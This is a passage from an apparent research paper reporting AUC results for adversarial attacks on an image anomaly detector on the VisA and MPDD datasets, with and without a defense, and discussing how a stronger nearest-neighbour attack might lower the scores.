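| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Without the defense, the AUC falls well below 0.5, so attacked flawless products usually look more defective than attacked faulty ones. With the defense, the faulty products usually look more defective again, but the AUC on VisA and MPDD is not far above chance. On VisA the defense-aware attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one, so a fully informed attacker could use the ordinary one. Both attacks rely on a model trained only on clean patches to imitate the search. An attacker with the stored patches could target the real neighbours, updating the choice of neighbours as the attack proceeds, as Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack does, and might push the AUC lower.
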